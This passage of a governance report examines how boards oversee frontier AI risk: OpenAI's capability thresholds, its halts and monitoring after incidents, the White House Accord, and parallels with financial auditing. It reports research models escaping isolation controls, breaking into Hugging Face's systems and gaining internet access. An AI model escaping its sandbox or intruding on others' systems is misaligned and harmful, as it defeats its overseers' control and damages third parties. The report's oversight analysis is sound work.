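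Very few directors publish a probability for the worst risk they oversee. Christiano warns that his figures are subjective, and they describe how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, not how much risk the board would accept. OpenAI has not published a maximum acceptable probability. Still, directors who privately agree on a figure like 15% would find it hard to justify treating the risk as remote.

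### How a capability threshold slowed development

The *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds, like Anthropic's, and OpenAI must add protections when a model crosses one. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework does not specify how much risk may remain after these protections are added, and the word "sufficiently" leaves executives considerable discretion.

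Even so, the Critical threshold affected OpenAI's model development in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model in development, might have reached it for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and that much of this work would remain paused until the work met the new standard. The company had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

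The threshold was only one reason for these limits. In July, a research model got past the controls isolating it from the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI cites both that incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders cannot tell how much the written threshold would have achieved alone. The threshold did have one clearly separate effect. Once OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers.

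On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model within days. The threshold thus delayed some work and changed the conditions of release, but did not keep the model off the market for long.

### The September halt and who ordered it

On September 20, monitoring detected that a research model had gained limited internet access from an environment meant to be isolated. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account and also summarises the rules OpenAI published in November.

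The timing of the first response can be checked against OpenAI's stated targets, which is rarely possible. In August, OpenAI had said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they were expected to pause the activity. In September, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for two and a half hours. OpenAI easily met the first target, but if the alert was in the most serious category, staff took about five times as long as the second target allowed.

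OpenAI has not made clear who ordered the longer halt. Its August announcement uses only "we" for the earlier pause, and 日本時事新聞 attributes the September one to the company. Management probably ordered both, because the August rules require the safety, security and research teams to stop suspicious work themselves, and no board committee could meet quickly enough to do it. Similarly, OpenAI delayed a new model's release in late September because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

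Managers can reasonably order an emergency stop. Directors are more useful beforehand, when the company chooses what will trigger one, and afterwards, when it wants to restart. Commercial pressure is strongest at the restart, since every idle day is expensive and competitors are still working. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt about its committee by disclosing whether directors had to approve the October 1 restart.

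Directors can also do little about warnings they never receive. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. It is unclear whether those warnings reached the committee. If they did not, the committee lacked information it needed to decide well when to use its power to stop a release.

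### The rules that followed

On September 28, during the halt, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A bank's test of its chatbot measures how often it was wrong in a sample, whereas a safety case would have to explain why the remaining failures would not cause a disaster, which is much harder to prove about a model whose abilities are still changing. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the current documents fall short of them.

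The November rules, published as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divide a model's life into three stages: isolated research, use by employees in their work, and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The second stage adds risk because the model can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment, and how easily people can monitor it, before it leaves isolation. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release.

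OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short at any stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check individual decisions and the board committee oversees them, but 日本時事新聞 reports no numerical pass mark for the reviews. The advisory group, which is internal, also decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree, so executives have considerable control over what the public learns.

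The most concrete rule is that OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. This rule avoids the sampling problems of an error rate because a single event triggers it. The online retailer could write a similar rule for its refund assistant, such as suspending payments the first time the assistant pays someone who never placed an order.

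OpenAI also built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It runs on the model's servers, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function, and if Control Room itself fails, output from frontier models stops. The system is well designed, but a 35-second stop would have made little difference in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. The automatic stop is more likely to fix that problem.

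### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, while OpenAI's halt was still in force. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The text fits on one page. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which closely resemble the ones listed companies already use for their accounts:

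| Layer in the accord | Nearest equivalent in financial reporting |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Checks on payments and accounting entries |
| An internal team that tests those controls and checks that the company fixes problems | Internal audit |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The external auditor |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and ensures the company fixes problems | The audit committee |

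The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the internal team should be "empowered", which presumably means engineers cannot ignore it.

The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It leaves open the possibility of later laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord sets no risk threshold and does not require signatories to state how much risk they will accept. Unlike companies under comply-or-explain codes, signatories do not have to explain departures from it.

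### Financial auditing as a model

The case for the accord is that directors cannot test a model themselves and depend on what others tell them. Under the accord, the people running the controls would no longer be the committee's only source of information. If management reported that a model was secure but the outside evaluator had broken its safeguards, directors would see both reports. An independent check would also help catch mismatches like those ASIC found between Australian companies' board reports and their risk appetite statements.

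Financial auditing has also improved under pressure. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made independent audit committees responsible for hiring the auditor and required executives to assess their financial controls. Corrections of past accounts by US listed companies peaked in 2006, probably because the new checks exposed old errors, and then fell for years. The law may not explain all of the improvement, but few investors would want to return to the earlier system.

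Financial auditors judge accounts against detailed accounting standards, a public regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Frontier models have no equivalent safeguards, and the accord does not supply them. Without a threshold, an evaluator could truthfully report that every control works as management intended, even if management intended to take far more risk than the public would accept. The UK's declaration on material controls has the same weakness. Power, who criticised risk appetite after the financial crisis, had argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that reassure people more reliably than they improve anything.

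OpenAI's history supports the critics. It already had internal controls and an independent board committee in July 2026, when its model broke into another company's systems. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that leading developers already have the kinds of safeguards the accord recommends and that these do not always work. OpenAI caught the September escape much faster, but it had strengthened its monitoring because of the July incident, well before anyone signed the accord.

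The accord's reporting structure is useful because a threshold would achieve little if nobody independent checked whether a company had crossed it. But the accord alone probably changes little for a developer that already has a board committee and outside testers. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards, which could eventually supply the missing thresholds. OpenAI has proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

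### What the signatories have done

It is not clear whether any of the six companies has created a board committee because of the accord. Several already had one they could point to. OpenAI's dates from 2024, and Anthropic's policy requires its board and trust to approve certain risk reports. Meta had already made its privacy and product compliance committee responsible for AI, and Alphabet had agreed to create a risk and compliance committee when it settled a lawsuit over antitrust. Those two committees have much broader jobs, so it would be more useful to know whether they now receive an outside evaluator's report on each frontier model.

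Progress is easier to see on the third layer. After the July incident, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and Anthropic has started giving independent evaluators access similar to its employees'. However, an investigation after an accident is not a regular audit, and the companies still choose whom to invite.

The accord could also acquire some legal force indirectly. If a listed signatory such as Alphabet, Meta or Nvidia told investors it followed the accord but had no outside evaluator, it might face the same kind of claim as a company that exaggerates its AI. Reports to the board committee could become evidence that its members breached their duty of oversight under Delaware law if they ignored repeated warnings that a model was breaking into other companies' systems.

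### What other boards can take from it

Advisers are already using the accord in their guidance to boards in general. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, recommend more active board oversight of AI. They work for EY, which sells audits and advice on technology risk, so EY would benefit if companies outside the AI industry started hiring external assessors too. Such companies already have a standard they can use. Deutscher reports that the start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at Fortune 500 companies.

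The online retailer could adopt all four layers fairly cheaply. The team running the refund assistant would monitor its errors, and internal audit would check a separate sample and test whether the shutdown works. An outside assessor might repeat those checks once a year, and all three would report their results to the audit committee. A company that uses AI only to summarise meetings would hardly need the last two layers.

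The retailer should also add the threshold that the accord leaves out, because a tolerance for wrong refunds is much easier to set than one for losing control of AI. It could ask its model supplier for the outside evaluator's latest report, as companies already ask their payroll and cloud providers for audit reports. If enough large customers required that report before buying, suppliers would have a commercial reason to comply with the accord's third layer even without a law.
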